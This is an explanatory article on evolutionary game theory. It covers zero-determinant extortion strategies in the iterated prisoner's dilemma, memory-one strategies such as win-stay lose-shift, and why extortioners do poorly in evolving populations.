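# The evolution of extortion strategies in repeated games

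## Repeated games and evolving populations

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. It is the standard model of cooperation between parties who cannot make binding agreements. In the repeated version, the same two players play many rounds, and each can base the next move on what happened before. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found that some strategies for the repeated game, called extortion strategies, guarantee their user a larger share of the gains from cooperation than the opponent gets. Biologists and game theorists then asked whether such a strategy would spread in a population whose members copy whoever is doing well.

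### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

Each player chooses, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. If both cooperate, each receives R (the reward). If both defect, each receives P (the punishment). If only one defects, the defector receives T (the temptation) and the cooperator receives S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting then gives a higher payoff whether the other player cooperates, because T exceeds R, or defects, because P exceeds S. If both players defect for this reason, each receives P, which is less than the R each would have received if both had cooperated.

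The donation game is a simple special case. To cooperate is to pay a cost c so that the other player receives a benefit b, with b greater than c, and to defect is to do nothing. That gives T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the values that Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games*, used in their main simulations, the payoffs per round are:

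| Own move | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 (R) | −1 (S) |
| Defect | 3 (T) | 0 (P) |

In a single round, each player does best to defect. Repetition can change this because the other player can respond. Suppose the opponent plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. Always cooperating with this opponent earns 2 in every round, while always defecting earns 3 in the first round and 0 after that. Cooperation is therefore the better choice if the game lasts more than one and a half rounds on average, that is, if the chance of a further round exceeds c/b, here one third. The end must be uncertain. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

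Axelrod (1992) described the condition as a long enough "shadow of the future" in *Citation Classic Commentary*, a short look back at the computer tournaments that made the repeated game famous. Most theory of extortion uses the limiting case, in which the game never ends, and compares average payoffs per round.

A long future makes cooperation possible but not certain. By the folk theorem of game theory, rational players in a long enough game can settle on almost any division of payoffs that leaves both above P. Whether players actually reach cooperation depends on the details of the evolutionary process as well as on the game, as Nowak (2026) stresses in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*.

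### Memory-one strategies

A strategy for the repeated game could in principle depend on the whole history of play. Much of the literature restricts players to memory-one strategies, which use only the last round. That round had one of four outcomes, so a memory-one strategy consists of four numbers: the probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD, where the player's own move comes first. The player's own payoffs in those four cases were R, S, T and P, and many authors label the probabilities accordingly. Five classic strategies look like this:

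| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit for tat | 1 | 1 − c/b | 1 | 1 − c/b |
| Win-stay lose-shift (WSLS) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Generous tit for tat cooperates after the opponent cooperates and, in the running example, forgives a defection with probability 2/3. Some authors use the name for any positive rate of forgiveness. A WSLS player repeats its last move after a good payoff (R or T) and changes it after a bad one (S or P), so it cooperates only if both players made the same move in the last round.

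Once both players have fixed their strategies, the four outcomes follow one another with known probabilities, and how often each outcome occurs determines the long-run payoffs. For example, when WSLS plays against always defect, it cooperates and gets −1, shifts to defection and gets 0, then shifts back to cooperation, and the cycle repeats. WSLS averages −0.5 per round, and the defector averages 1.5.

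Even very rare mistakes matter a good deal here. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another mistake breaks the pattern. Over a long game they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes and average 1 instead of 2. Two WSLS players recover within two rounds, because after the accident both defect once, get a bad payoff, and go back to cooperating. Against an unconditional cooperator, a WSLS player who defects by accident gets T, treats it as a success, and keeps defecting until the next mistake. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, attributed the success of WSLS in their evolutionary simulations to its ability to repair errors and exploit players who never retaliate.

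With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoff formulas in Hilbe and colleagues give the following averages per round for the player in the row, in the limit where mistakes are very rare:

| | vs tit for tat | vs WSLS | vs always cooperate | vs always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| WSLS | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Always cooperate | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |

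### How a population evolves

Evolutionary game theory replaces the reasoning player with a population. Each member has a fixed strategy and receives an average payoff from playing the repeated game with the others. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, distinguish a genetic and a cultural interpretation of this process. In the genetic interpretation, organisms inherit their strategies, and those with higher payoffs leave more offspring. In the cultural interpretation, individuals imitate others who do better, which takes very little intelligence. In the study of extortion, "evolution" covers both processes and also learning from experience.

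A common model of imitation works in small steps. Everyone plays everyone else, in what theorists call a well-mixed population. The model then picks two players at random, a focal player who may change strategy and a role model, and the focal player adopts the role model's strategy with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(\pi_{\text{role}} - \pi_{\text{focal}})}}$$

where the two π's are the players' average payoffs and s is the selection strength. With equal payoffs the probability is one half. With s = 1, a role model who earns one unit more wins the focal player over 73% of the time, and one who earns a unit less still does so 27% of the time. At s = 10 the imitator almost never makes the wrong choice; at s = 0 payoffs are irrelevant and strategies spread or vanish by luck alone, which biologists call neutral drift. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion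 and Fixation*, took the formula from statistical physics, where the inverse of s would be a temperature, because it covers the whole range from pure chance to strict imitation of the better paid. From time to time a player also tries a strategy at random. That is mutation, and without it a strategy that had died out could never return.

In an infinitely large population chance averages out, and a differential equation, the replicator equation, describes the change in the share x of each strategy:

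$$\dot{x}_i = x_i(\pi_i - \bar{\pi})$$

Here π̄ is the average payoff in the whole population, so a strategy grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when it is below. In a population where a share x plays WSLS and the rest always defect, the table gives WSLS players an average payoff of 2.5x − 0.5 and defectors 1.5x. The difference is x − 0.5, so WSLS takes over if more than half the players use it, and defectors take over if fewer than half do. This threshold is called an invasion barrier. Some other pairs of strategies have no barrier. For example, always defect earns exactly 1 more than always cooperate at every mixture, so it drives out unconditional cooperators from any starting point. Two strategies can also coexist, if each does better when it is rare, or be neutral, if neither ever has an advantage.

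Finite populations differ in two ways. One is that nobody plays against themselves, which changes the averages. In a population of ten, WSLS players and defectors earn the same when seven of the ten use WSLS, not five. The other is that chance never averages out completely. A single newcomer with a worse strategy sometimes takes over, and one with a better strategy often disappears. The useful quantity is therefore the fixation probability, the chance that one newcomer's strategy spreads to all N players. For processes that change one player at a time it is

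$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \prod_{j=1}^{k} \gamma_j}$$

where γ_j is the chance that the number of players with the new strategy falls from j to j − 1, divided by the chance that it rises from j to j + 1. Under the imitation rule above, γ_j equals e raised to the power −s times the newcomers' payoff advantage when there are j of them. If the new strategy makes no difference to payoffs, every γ_j is 1 and ρ comes to 1/N. This is the benchmark: selection favours a replacement if its fixation probability exceeds 1/N and opposes it if the probability is lower.

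In the population of ten, with s = 1, a lone WSLS player among nine defectors has about a 1.5% chance of taking over, far below the neutral 10%. A lone defector among nine WSLS players has about an 11% chance. Many studies assume that mutations are so rare that each newcomer has either taken over or died out before the next one appears. Under that assumption, these two probabilities determine the long-run outcome, in which the population spends a little over seven times as long in universal defection as in universal WSLS.

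### Evolutionary stability

Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, defined an evolutionarily stable strategy as one that no mutant strategy can outperform when everyone in a population adopts it. In a very large population, a resident strategy is stable against a mutant if residents earn more against residents than the mutant does, or if those payoffs are equal and residents earn more against the mutant than the mutant earns against itself. In the table, WSLS is stable against all three rivals, since it earns 2 against itself and none of the others earns more than 1.5 against it. Tit for tat fails the test because error-prone tit-for-tat players average 1 against each other, while an unconditional cooperator earns 2 against them.

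This definition is not enough when the population is small. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues proposed two conditions instead. A single mutant must earn less than the residents, and its fixation probability must be below 1/N. The example of ten players shows why the second condition is needed. A lone defector among nine WSLS players earns 1.5 while they earn about 1.7, so selection works against the defector at first. Yet the defector's chance of taking over is above 10%, because the number of defectors can rise by luck past the point where they start to earn more than WSLS players. By Nowak and colleagues' formula for weak selection, WSLS meets both conditions against always defect only in populations of more than 14.

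A strategy that is stable against a few named rivals may not be stable in a real population, which can produce many others. Nowak describes cooperation as never fully stable. Reciprocators gradually become more lenient, which doesn't lower their payoffs while everyone cooperates, until the population is forgiving enough for defectors to invade. How often this happens depends heavily on population size and mutation rate. In simulations that allowed all memory-one strategies, Nowak found that populations of 100 players with rare mutation stayed at low payoffs in many prisoner's dilemmas. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1%, the population reached the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma tried.

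### Winning every match and dying out

A player who always defects in the donation game never earns less than the opponent, because a defector never donates. Against WSLS, the defector scores 1.5 and the opponent −0.5. In a population of two defectors and eight WSLS players, however, the defectors average 1.33 and the WSLS players average 1.44, because WSLS players do well against one another. Imitators compare those averages, so defection tends to become less common even though no defector has lost a match. Conversely, tit for tat can never finish meaningfully ahead of an opponent, yet it won both of Axelrod's tournaments on total points. An extortioner, unlike a defector, gives the opponent a reason to cooperate and then takes the larger share of the gains. This strategy looks unbeatable between two fixed players, but Hilbe and colleagues point out that in evolution a strategy spreads or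 disappears according to what its users earn across the whole population, including against each other.

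## How an extortion strategy fixes the split of payoffs

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a player can earn twice as much as its opponent by cooperating with probability 5/7 after the opponent cooperates and always defecting after the opponent defects. Each time the opponent cooperates, it loses 1 and gets back 5/7 × 3 on average in the next round, a net gain of 8/7. The player gains 3 from the same act and loses 5/7 on average by responding to it, a net gain of 16/7. When the opponent defects, neither player gains or loses anything as a result. The player's gains are therefore twice the opponent's, however often and in whatever order the opponent cooperates.

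This rule is an extortion strategy with an extortion factor χ of 2. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) proved that a player can enforce any χ above 1. Extortion strategies belong to a larger family, the zero-determinant (ZD) strategies, which force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs. In an online discussion of the paper, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), Press recalled that the discovery began with a program that kept crashing. The program searched for stable memory-one strategies and assumed that each player's strategy affects that player's own score. This assumption is false at some points in the space of strategies, and Press noticed that the crashes all lay on a plane. Dyson worked out the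 general equations within a day.

### Why the relation holds against every opponent

Press and Dyson's proof uses determinants. Hilbe and colleagues give a more elementary proof, which tracks how the enforcing player X's probability of cooperating changes from one round to the next. If X and the opponent Y both cooperated in the last round, this probability goes from 1 to p_CC, a change of p_CC − 1. If X cooperated and Y defected, the change is p_CD − 1. If X defected, the probability starts at 0, so the change is p_DC if Y cooperated and p_DD if Y defected.

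Now suppose that X has chosen the four probabilities so that each of these changes equals the same linear combination of the two players' payoffs in the round just played:

$$
\begin{aligned}
p_{CC} - 1 &= \alpha R + \beta R + \gamma \\
p_{CD} - 1 &= \alpha S + \beta T + \gamma \\
p_{DC} &= \alpha T + \beta S + \gamma \\
p_{DD} &= \alpha P + \beta P + \gamma
\end{aligned}
$$

Then, whatever Y does, the expected change in X's probability of cooperating after any round is α times X's expected payoff in that round, plus β times Y's, plus γ. Add up these changes over N rounds. The intermediate terms cancel, and what remains is X's probability of cooperating at the end minus the probability at the start. That difference can't be larger than 1 or smaller than −1, so when we divide it by N it shrinks to zero as the game goes on. The average payoffs therefore satisfy

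$$\alpha \pi_X + \beta \pi_Y + \gamma = 0$$

Y's strategy does not appear in this equation, so Y's behaviour determines where on the line the two payoffs fall but cannot move them off it. The rule with probability 5/7, for example, gives 16/7 to 8/7 against an unconditional cooperator, 16/19 to 8/19 against WSLS and 0 to 0 against a defector, so its payoff is always twice its opponent's. Most memory-one strategies do not confine the payoffs to a line. In the previous section's table, for instance, the payoffs of WSLS and its opponents do not fall on one straight line.

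When both players use memory-one strategies, a four-by-four table gives the probability of each outcome given the previous one, and in the long run each outcome has a stable frequency. In the original proof, Press and Dyson showed that for any four numbers f attached to the four outcomes, the long-run average of f is proportional to the determinant of a certain matrix. One column contains the four changes above, (p_CC − 1, p_CD − 1, p_DC, p_DD), and depends only on X's strategy. Another depends only on Y's strategy, and a third is f itself. A determinant is zero whenever two columns are proportional. So if X makes its own column equal to αS_X + βS_Y + γ, where S_X and S_Y list the two players' payoffs in the four outcomes, the long-run average of that combination must be zero.

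A memory-one strategy drawn at random will almost never be a ZD strategy. In the donation game, a strategy is ZD only if p_CC + p_DD equals p_CD + p_DC. Tit for tat meets this condition because both sums are 1, but WSLS does not because its first sum is 2 and its second is 0.

### The formula for extortion

To extort, X needs the line on which its surplus is χ times Y's:

$$\pi_X - P = \chi(\pi_Y - P)$$

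This corresponds to α = φ, β = −φχ and γ = φ(χ − 1)P, where φ is a positive number that X can still choose. Substituting these values gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
p_{CC} &= 1 - \varphi(\chi - 1)(R - P) \\
p_{CD} &= 1 - \varphi\left[\chi(T - P) + (P - S)\right] \\
p_{DC} &= \varphi\left[(T - P) + \chi(P - S)\right] \\
p_{DD} &= 0
\end{aligned}
$$

All four must lie between 0 and 1. If T + S is greater than 2P, as it is in both examples in this section, the second condition is the tightest, and φ can take any value in the range

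$$0 < \varphi \le \frac{1}{\chi(T - P) + (P - S)}$$

Some φ is therefore available for every χ, however large. Press and Dyson measure φ in units of P − S, so their formulas look slightly different. The last line of the strategy is the same for all extortioners, who always defect after mutual defection.

φ has no effect on the long-run split. It controls how readily X changes its move. In the donation game with χ = 2, the largest possible φ is 1/7 and gives (5/7, 0, 5/7, 0), the rule at the start of this section. Halving φ gives (6/7, 1/2, 5/14, 0). A player with this second strategy tends to repeat its own last move, so its rewards and punishments arrive more slowly, but against a constant cooperator it also cooperates in 5/7 of all rounds. At φ = 0 X would simply repeat its first move for ever, and the relation would no longer hold.

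Press and Dyson's example uses the most common payoffs, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. With χ = 3, the upper limit on φ is 1/13, and the midpoint of the range, 1/26, gives the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). If Y always cooperates, X switches from cooperation to defection with probability 2/13 and back with probability 7/26, so in the long run it cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds. X earns 3 in those rounds and 5 in the rest, an average of 41/11 (about 3.73). Y earns 3 and 0, an average of 21/11 (about 1.91). Their surpluses over P = 1 are 30/11 and 10/11, a ratio of exactly 3. If both players always cooperated, each would have a surplus of 2.

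### Why the opponent does best to cooperate

Y cannot change the ratio, but it can change the amounts. In the example just given, three times X's payoff plus twice Y's is 15 when Y cooperates, whether X cooperates (3 × 3 + 2 × 3) or defects (3 × 5 + 2 × 0). If Y defects, this weighted sum is 10 when X cooperates and 5 when X defects. Its long-run average can therefore reach 15 only if Y cooperates in essentially every round. Because X's strategy forces π_X to equal 3π_Y − 2, the average weighted sum equals 11π_Y − 6. Y's payoff therefore rises with the sum, reaching its maximum of 21/11 when Y fully cooperates. The same argument works in any prisoner's dilemma in which two players do better by cooperating than by taking turns to exploit each other, with weights of R − S on X's payoff and T − R on Y's.

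In the donation game the result is even simpler. If Y cooperates in a share y of the rounds, the payoffs are

$$\pi_Y = \frac{b^2 - c^2}{\chi b + c}\,y, \qquad \pi_X = \chi \pi_Y$$

With b = 3, c = 1 and χ = 2, Y gets 8/7 times its cooperation rate y. When Y cooperates more, its payoff rises, and X's payoff rises by twice as much. An opponent that considers only its own score therefore does best by always cooperating. In Press and Dyson's simulations, opponents that adjusted their strategies in small steps always reached the highest score available to them.

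X can demand more, but then Y has less to gain by cooperating. With the largest possible φ, the extortioner in the donation game cooperates with probability (b + χc)/(c + χb) after the opponent cooperates and never after it defects. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the results are:

| Extortion factor χ | X's chance of returning cooperation | X's payoff | Y's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
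| 1 (tit for tat) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.29 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 2.58 | 0.26 |
| Limit as χ grows | 0.33 | 2.67 | 0 |

Raising χ from 2 to 10 cuts opponent Y's payoff by more than three quarters but raises extortioner X's by only 0.29. In the limit of large χ, Y gains nothing by cooperating and might as well defect. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the scores approach 13/3 for X and 1 for Y, which is what Y would get from mutual defection. As Press and Dyson put it, X's greed is limited by the need to leave Y some incentive to cooperate.

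The title of Press and Dyson's paper refers to strategies that "dominate" an opponent, by which they meant that an extortioner never earns less than its opponent. The word has caused some confusion, because in game theory one strategy dominates another if it earns at least as much against every opponent. Hilbe and colleagues point out that extortion strategies don't do this. Against an unconditional cooperator, for example, always defecting earns 3, more than any extortioner in the table.

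### Equalizers

If X sets α to zero, its own payoff drops out of the relation and only Y's remains. The result is an equalizer, a ZD strategy that fixes the opponent's score. X can set that score to any value from P to R, whatever Y does.

In the donation game, a simple kind of equalizer depends only on Y's last move and cooperates with a probability that is c/b higher after cooperation than after defection. With b = 3 and c = 1, the difference is 1/3. Cooperating lowers Y's payoff by 1 but raises its expected return by 1/3 × 3 = 1, so Y does equally well by cooperating or defecting. Generous tit for tat, which cooperates with probability 1 after cooperation and 2/3 after defection, is an equalizer that gives every opponent an average of 2, even one that always defects. At the other extreme, the equalizer with probabilities 1/3 and 0 holds every opponent to an average of 0. This strategy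 is also the limit of extortion in the last row of the table.

X cannot fix its own score this way, because the only feasible solution to the equations is never to change one's move, which enforces nothing. In an online discussion with Press and Dyson, Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak wrote that they had already known about equalizers, which fix an opponent's payoff, but not about the other linear relations in the ZD family. Press suggested there that two players who both understand equalizers could make an enforceable treaty, in which each sets the other's score to R. Neither could gain by breaking it, since each player's score would depend only on the other's strategy.

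### Longer memory does not help the opponent

An extortioner of this kind remembers only the last round. Press and Dyson proved that if X's strategy stays fixed, Y cannot escape by remembering more, such as by using the last thousand moves to work out when X is about to cooperate. X reacts only to the last round, so older history affects the match only through Y's next move. Suppose that after mutual cooperation Y sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects, depending on what happened much earlier. Averaging over those earlier histories, weighted by how often they occur, gives a single probability that Y cooperates after mutual cooperation. Doing the same for the other three outcomes gives a memory-one strategy for Y that leaves each player's long-run score exactly as it was under the longer-memory strategy.

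Press and Dyson showed in the same way that Y gains nothing by switching strategies, even by doing so at every move. The elementary proof covers both cases because it doesn't depend on any property of Y's strategy. The economist Drew Fudenberg gave Press a more intuitive explanation. Only the players' own reactions connect the rounds of a repeated game, so a player has reason to look further back only if the other player does.

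Longer memory does not help the enforcing player either. In *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, Dimou and McAvoy (2025) proved that if a player can enforce a payoff relation with unlimited memory, it can also enforce that relation using only the opponent's last move and its own probability of cooperating in the last round. For linear relations in the donation game, the opponent's last move is enough.

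These results concern a match between two players, X and Y, in which X never changes its strategy. Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, adds that the averaging argument works only if Y's memory is short compared with the length of the match. If Y refuses to cooperate for a long time, hoping for better terms, it is in a sense using a single strategy with a very long memory. Whether this raises Y's payoff depends on whether X eventually changes its strategy, and the theorem assumes that it will not.

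### A fixed rule as an ultimatum

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Press and Dyson argue that extortion turns the repeated prisoner's dilemma into this game. X's fixed rule is the proposal, which Y accepts by cooperating or rejects by defecting. Rejection leaves both with P. With χ = 2 in the donation game, X in effect offers Y 8/7 out of a total of 24/7, and both get zero if Y rejects.

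How Y should respond depends on whether it thinks X might change its strategy. Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of opponent. An "evolutionary" opponent adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score, treats X as part of the environment, and accepts any offer above P. Sigmund and Nowak objected to the word "evolutionary" because individual players adapt and only populations evolve. An opponent with a "theory of mind" realises that X chose its strategy and could choose another, so it may defect for a while, which lowers both scores, to get a smaller χ. This can work if X is watching, but Y only loses by resisting if X has fixed its strategy and gone away.

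A player can refuse extortion without understanding X's motives. Tit for tat forces both players' payoffs to be equal, and an extortioner forces its own surplus over P to be χ times the other player's. Both conditions can hold only if both surpluses are zero, so in the long run each player gets P. Shulman notes that a player rejecting an unfair ultimatum would behave the same way, though tit for tat only copies moves.

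Extortion of this kind differs from an explicit threat, which works only if the other party understands and believes a statement about what someone will do later. An extortioner makes no such statement. Y discovers the terms by playing, and can end up complying without knowing that X is extorting it. Someone whose threat has been refused must also decide whether to carry out a punishment that usually harms both players. An extortioner with a fixed rule doesn't face that decision, because the rule prescribes punishment after a defection. Its credibility still depends on whether X will keep to a rule that is earning it nothing.

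Y can also cooperate only part of the time. If it cooperates half the time, it gets half the payoff of full cooperation. The punishment is mild compared with what people usually mean by extortion. X takes most of the gains from cooperation, or withholds them, but it cannot leave Y worse off than mutual defection would. In the donation game, Y's long-run payoff against an extortioner never falls below zero, which is what Y could secure against anyone by always defecting.

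### Finite, discounted and noisy games

The payoff ratio is exact only in a game that never ends, but Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, showed that the error in a finite match has a fixed limit. X's total expected surplus minus χ times Y's stays between −1/φ and 1/φ however long the match, because X's probability of cooperating can never change by more than 1. For the rule with probability 5/7, φ is 1/7 and the limit is 7 units, which is up to 0.7 per round in a match of 10 rounds and 0.007 in a match of 1,000. The slower strategy (6/7, 1/2, 5/14, 0) has half the φ, so its limit is twice as large. Ueda's result also covers opponents that alternate between ever longer stretches of cooperation and defection, against whom average payoffs may never converge.

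By defecting in the first round, an extortioner X can ensure that the error never favours its opponent Y. X's probability of cooperating is then zero at the start and cannot be lower later, so X's expected surplus is always at least χ times Y's. However, this bound gives Y no reason to cooperate in a known last round.

Many models instead assume that after each round there is a fixed probability w that another will follow. This is equivalent to discounting, in which a payoff one round later is worth only w times as much. Ichinose and Masuda (2018), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, found that extortion is possible only if

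$$w > \max\left(\frac{T - R}{T - P},\ \frac{P - S}{R - S}\right)$$

The threshold is 1/2 for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the donation game it is c/b, here 1/3, which is also the threshold above which cooperating with a tit-for-tat player yields a higher payoff than defecting. An extortioner must now defect in the first round, because it could never recover the loss from cooperating first with an opponent that always defects.

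As games get shorter, mild extortion becomes impossible first. To enforce a particular χ in the donation game, w has to be at least (χc + b)/(χb + c), which is 5/7 for χ = 2. X's reward is worth less to Y because the game may end before it arrives, so X has to return cooperation more often, with probability 5/7 divided by w. At w = 5/7, when games last three and a half rounds on average, that probability reaches 1, and X plays tit for tat with a defection in the first round. This strategy, suspicious tit for tat, is then extortionate and gets twice its opponent's payoff. At w = 1/2 the smallest χ that X can enforce is 5. Dimou and McAvoy proved that no strategy, however long its memory, can enforce equal payoffs (χ = 1) in a prisoner's dilemma unless the game is infinite.

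Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose (2021), in *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors*, studied games in which each player sometimes misreads the other's move. Equalizers disappear when the error rate reaches (R − P)/(T + R − P − S), which is one third in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Below that rate, they need longer games than they would without errors. In the same donation game, by Mamiya and colleagues' formula, the minimum w rises from 1/3 with no errors to 0.42 if players misread one move in ten and to 0.56 if they misread one in five.

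Extortion is more easily disrupted by errors. The equations imply that, even if the same game never ends, X can force its payoff to rise by 2 for every 1 that Y gains only if the error rate is at most one in seven. With any errors, X can no longer tie this relation to P, the payoff for mutual defection, because it will sometimes mistake a defection for cooperation and reward it. Suppose that X misreads one move in ten and raises its chance of returning cooperation from 0.71 to 0.89 to compensate. An opponent that always cooperates then gets 1.41 to X's 2.20, a much more even split than two to one. An opponent that always defects gets 0.27, while X loses 0.09 per round because it sometimes rewards defection by mistake.

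## Why extortioners lose in large populations

When two extortioners play each other, each forces its own surplus to be a multiple of the other's. With χ = 2 in the donation game, each player's payoff has to be twice the other's, so both payoffs have to be zero. If both players use the rule (5/7, 0, 5/7, 0) and start by cooperating, each opening move starts a chain of cooperative replies that has a 2/7 chance of ending at every step. Both chains have ended after about five rounds on average. Extortioners never cooperate after mutual defection, so the two then defect until one cooperates by mistake and starts another short chain.

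In an evolving population, this penalty grows as extortioners succeed. Sigmund and Nowak pointed out in their online discussion with Press and Dyson that a successful strategy gains users, through offspring or imitation, and those users meet one another more often. WSLS players benefit from this because they earn 2 per round from each other, but extortioners have one fewer opponent to extort each time another player adopts their strategy.

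### Extortioners among cooperators

The effect is easiest to see in a large population that contains only extortioners and unconditional cooperators. An extortioner with χ = 2 gets 16/7 (about 2.29) per round from a cooperator, who gets 8/7 (about 1.14). Two cooperators get 2 each, and two extortioners get nothing. The averages therefore depend on how common extortion is:

| Share of extortioners | Extortioner's average payoff | Cooperator's average payoff |
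|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.29 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 2.06 | 1.91 |
| 20% | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.14 | 1.57 |
| 90% | 0.23 | 1.23 |
| Close to 100% | 0 | 1.14 |

In every row, an extortioner earns exactly twice as much as a cooperator in each match between them. Yet when 90% of the population extorts, cooperators earn more than five times as much as extortioners overall. A cooperator gets at least 1.14 from every opponent, while an extortioner gets 2.29 from one opponent in ten and nothing from the other nine.

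The two strategies settle at the share where their averages are equal. Let x be the share of extortioners. Against a cooperator, an extortioner earns more than another cooperator would, by

$$\frac{\chi(b^2 - c^2)}{\chi b + c} - (b - c) = \frac{(b - c)\,c(\chi - 1)}{\chi b + c}$$

Against an extortioner, a cooperator earns more than another extortioner would, by

$$\frac{b^2 - c^2}{\chi b + c} - 0 = \frac{(b - c)(b + c)}{\chi b + c}$$

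The first advantage arises in a share 1 − x of all matches and the second in a share x. They balance when

$$(1 - x)\,c(\chi - 1) = x\,(b + c)$$

so extortioners and cooperators coexist in the ratio c(χ − 1) to (b + c), as Hilbe and colleagues found. In the running example this is one extortioner to four cooperators. The balance is stable, because extortioners earn more than cooperators below a share of 20% and less above it.

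Greedier extortioners end up more common, but everyone gets a lower payoff. When χ rises from 5 to 10, extortioners go from half the population to outnumbering cooperators nine to four, and the average payoff falls from 1.25 to 0.79. Cooperators get so little from a greedy extortioner that, to do well, they need either many other cooperators around or many extortioners who are doing badly.

### The five-strategy game

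Hilbe and colleagues worked out how an extortioner fares against the four classic strategies as well as against itself. With b = 3, c = 1 and χ = 2, and with very rare mistakes, the player in the row earns on average:

| | vs tit for tat | vs WSLS | vs extortioner | vs always cooperate | vs always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| WSLS | 1 | 2 | 0.42 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
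| Extortioner | 0 | 0.84 | 0 | 2.29 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 2 | 0.5 | 1.14 | 2 | −1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Extortioners and unconditional defectors earn zero against themselves and against each other. In a population of N players using only these two strategies, selection favors neither, so their shares drift at random. A single extortioner among defectors takes over with probability 1/N, the same as a neutral mutant.

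Tit for tat weakly dominates the extortioner when only those two strategies are present. Both get 0 against an extortioner, but against a tit-for-tat player, tit for tat gets 1 and an extortioner gets 0. The advantage equals tit for tat's share of the population, so it is tiny while tit for tat is rare. A single tit-for-tat player has no advantage because there is no other tit-for-tat player to play against.

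WSLS does better than extortion at every mixture of the two, although it loses every match against an extortioner, averaging 0.42 per round to the extortioner's 0.84. The match repeats a short cycle. After mutual defection, the WSLS player switches to cooperation because its payoff was 0, while the extortioner defects again and gains 3. The WSLS player loses 1 and switches back to defection. With probability 5/7, the extortioner now cooperates, so the WSLS player gains 3 and the extortioner loses 1, and then both defect again. With probability 2/7, the extortioner defects instead, which returns them to mutual defection immediately. The cycle lasts 19/7 rounds on average, with average total payoffs of 16/7 for the extortioner and 8/7 for the WSLS player.

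If one player in ten uses WSLS and the rest extort, the WSLS players average 0.58 a round and the extortioners 0.08. Most of the WSLS players' score comes from games against extortioners, which earn them 0.42 a round, while extortioners earn nothing against each other. The rest comes from games against the few other WSLS players, which earn 2 a round. When WSLS is common, its users earn close to 2 a round on average, far more than the 0.84 an extortioner gets against each of them. The payoff formulas show that WSLS players also outscore extortioners for every b greater than c and every extortion factor.

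Universal extortion is much easier to invade than universal defection, even though both populations defect all the time, because a newcomer who cooperates gets −1 from a defector and 1.14 from an extortioner. In a population of 100 with one unconditional cooperator, the cooperator averages 1.14. Each of the 99 extortioners makes 2.29 in its match with the cooperator and nothing in the other 98, an average of 0.02. This contradicts Shulman's suggestion, in a comment under his essay, that extortion would be collectively stable in the same way as always defecting because extortioners who meet each other keep defecting.

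The stable mixture of extortioners and cooperators doesn't last either once other strategies are available. Everyone in it earns 1.83, but a defector would earn 2.4 and a win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) player 2.08, so both can invade. Hilbe and colleagues list tit for tat as a third invader, but by their own payoff formulas it would earn only 1.6.

A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player can earn more by switching to another strategy. Hilbe and colleagues state that no Nash equilibrium of the five-strategy game contains the extortioner, and the table shows why this is almost exactly right. Always defect earns at least as much as the extortioner in every column, and more against WSLS and always cooperate, so an extortioner who met either of those would do better to defect. If there are tit-for-tat players but no WSLS players or unconditional cooperators, an extortioner would do better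 to switch to tit for tat. The only remaining case is a mixture of extortioners and defectors, in which everyone earns zero. If extortioners make up no more than 7/15 of the mixture, no switch earns more than zero, so it is technically a Nash equilibrium. It is fragile, though, because tit-for-tat players can drift in without earning less than the others, and as soon as there are a few of them they earn more than everyone else.

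WSLS, by contrast, is a strict equilibrium in this example, meaning that any player who abandoned it would earn less. This requires b > 2c. Otherwise, a defector earns at least as much from WSLS players (b/2) as they earn from each other (b − c).

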